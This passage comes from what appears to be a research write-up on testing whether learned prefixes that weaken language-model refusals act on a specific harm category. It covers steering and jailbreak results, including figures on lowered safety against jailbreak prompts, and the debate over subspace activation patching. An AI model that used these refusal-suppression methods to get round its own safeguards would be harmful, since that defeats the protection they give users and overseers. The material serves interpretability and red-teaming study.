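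A related intervention blocks attention to the prefix from some positions. If the template and reply can attend to the prefix but the request's words can't, a prefix that works by shifting the concept should stop working. If it still works, it must act directly on the later positions. If instead only the request's words can attend to the prefix, a category shift should stay mostly intact.

The prefix could produce a clear positive result on the location test without changing the concept. It could instead lower a general harmfulness signal that forms at the concept words, since those are often the words that make a request harmful. The location test therefore has to be combined with tests on requests from other categories.

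### Specificity: everything else

If v belongs to one category, adding it should have little effect on refused requests from other categories or on harmless requests that the model already answers. In the invented example, v from prefix A raises success on unsupported requests from 5% to only 9%, while v from prefix B raises it to 72%. A result like B's refutes the category claim even if v passes the other tests. The interaction measure for crossed prefixes also applies to crossed steering vectors.

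However, even random directions can work better on some categories than others. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, they made Llama 3 8B comply with 27% of malware and hacking requests, 8% of sexual content requests and 6% of expert advice requests. So if the mean shift from a hacking prefix worked four times as often on hacking requests as on expert advice requests, it would be no more selective than a random direction.

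The opposite mistake is to conclude that an intervention is specific because the model still refuses other requests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined steering that was meant to reduce over-refusal. They tested five methods on four models and checked three things: general abilities, refusal of ordinary harmful requests, and refusal of the same harmful requests with jailbreak text in front. The last check used 25 jailbreak prompts on each of 100 requests. The table shows how often the models remained safe, and the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points:

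| Model | Ordinary harmful requests: before | Change | With jailbreak text: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

The steered models mostly kept their general abilities and usually refused ordinary harmful requests about as often as before, so most of these interventions would have passed those two standard checks. Yet every method made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even though these versions of the methods were designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

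Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreak text moves harmful requests closer to harmless ones, where steering towards compliance affects them too. They base this partly on a two-dimensional plot, which may hide other differences. A simpler possible explanation is that jailbroken requests are already close to the threshold for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal score is above 0, an ordinary harmful request scores 4 and a jailbroken one scores 0.5. An intervention that lowers every score by 1 leaves the ordinary request at 3 and the jailbroken one at −0.5. The model then refuses only the ordinary request, even though the intervention lowered both scores equally.

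A learned prefix that weakens refusal on every subject could look category-specific for the same reason. Measuring the probability of refusal, not just whether the model refuses, would reveal the general weakening. If that probability fell from 0.999 to 0.9, the success rate would hardly change, but the log-odds of refusal would fall from 6.9 to 2.2. Testing borderline requests from other categories would also reveal it, because a small weakening is enough to change the model's reply to them.

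### How patching a subspace can mislead

The necessity test sets one component of a representation to its value from another run. Researchers call this subspace activation patching, and Makelov and colleagues showed that it can make a direction seem to carry information that the model never reads from it. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

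so the output is always x. The network ignores h₁, which varies with the input. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal.

We can also patch the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The two inputs differ by 4 along h₁ and by 0 along h₂, and the patch spreads this difference evenly over both, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, as if the direction carried the input, but the information comes from h₁, which the network ignores, and changes the output through h₂, which the network never uses without the patch.

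Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They optimised a direction inside one layer so that patching it would reverse the model's choice between Mary and John. On unseen sentences with different names and wording, the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next matrix's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that finding one is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

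Makelov and colleagues found much more consistent results in the residual stream. Patching a direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, which reversed it on average. The reduction was 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the main downstream attention heads, and 123.6% when they patched the whole representation. Everything that reaches a later layer at that token passes through the residual stream, so the signal can't bypass the patch. They therefore recommend patching there, and checking how the model uses a direction as well as its effect on the output.

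Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, variation that a later matrix maps to zero is an ordinary feature of representations, and a faithful direction can include some of it. As an example, they take h₃ in the toy network and remove the part that doesn't affect the output. A patch from input 5 into input 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the direction that carries the signal.

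But that result depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part shorter than a unit vector. If it is scaled to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the toy network has a single output and a patch along the only direction that affects it replaces that output completely. The toy example therefore shows how a patch can mislead, but it can't show whether the proposed test detects the problem.

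Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The patch inside the GPT-2 layer changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also note that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components often contribute to one answer. Both positions are reasonable, so a study of prefixes should report both changes in the probability of refusal and the number of replies that change.

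In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer it was fitted to. They recommend fitting on many examples and testing on separate ones. The same applies to v, because a test on the requests used to estimate it can't rule out that v contains fixes for those requests.

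### Splitting the shift

Learned prefixes avoid some of these problems because v is an average of shifts that the prefix produces in the residual stream, rather than a direction optimised to make a patch succeed. But one part of v can still make it resemble a category while another part changes the behaviour.

Suppose v has a length of 5, with 3 units pointing away from refusal and 4 along a perpendicular direction that tracks whether a document is present. Its cosine similarity to the document direction is 4/5, or 0.8, so it looks like a category direction. Adding v makes the model answer and removing it brings the refusals back, but all of this would be true even if the 4 units along the document direction had no effect on the model's behaviour.

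The remedy is to test the parts separately. If r is the general refusal direction, estimated from other categories, then

v = (v · r) r + v_rest

and the researcher can add either part without the other. If the first part does as well as v, the prefix works by suppressing refusal. If v_rest works on the category, beats random vectors of its own length and leaves other categories alone, there is good evidence for a category-level effect. It is also possible that neither part is enough alone. If the model answers only once its refusal score has fallen by 4, and the two parts lower it by 3 and 2, both are necessary. Undoing each part while the prefix is present would show this.

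Removing one refusal direction doesn't guarantee that the remainder, v_rest, has no effect on refusal in general. One method that Goyal and Daumé tested makes its steering direction perpendicular to a direction for refusing harmful requests, but it still lowered safety against jailbreaks by 9 to 25 percentage points. Testing v_rest on other categories is therefore essential. It is also essential to repeat that test with refusal directions estimated from different samples, because the choice of sample changed Joad and colleagues' ablation results so much.

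The last comparison uses another category's direction. The researcher trains a second prefix on unsupported requests, scales its mean shift to the same length as v, and adds it to requests about missing documents. If it works as well as v, the effect isn't specific to missing documents, even if the two vectors are very different. The second category should be distant from the first. Hate speech and crime, for example, have such similar directions in Gemma that each vector would probably work on both categories even if the model's refusals depended on the category.
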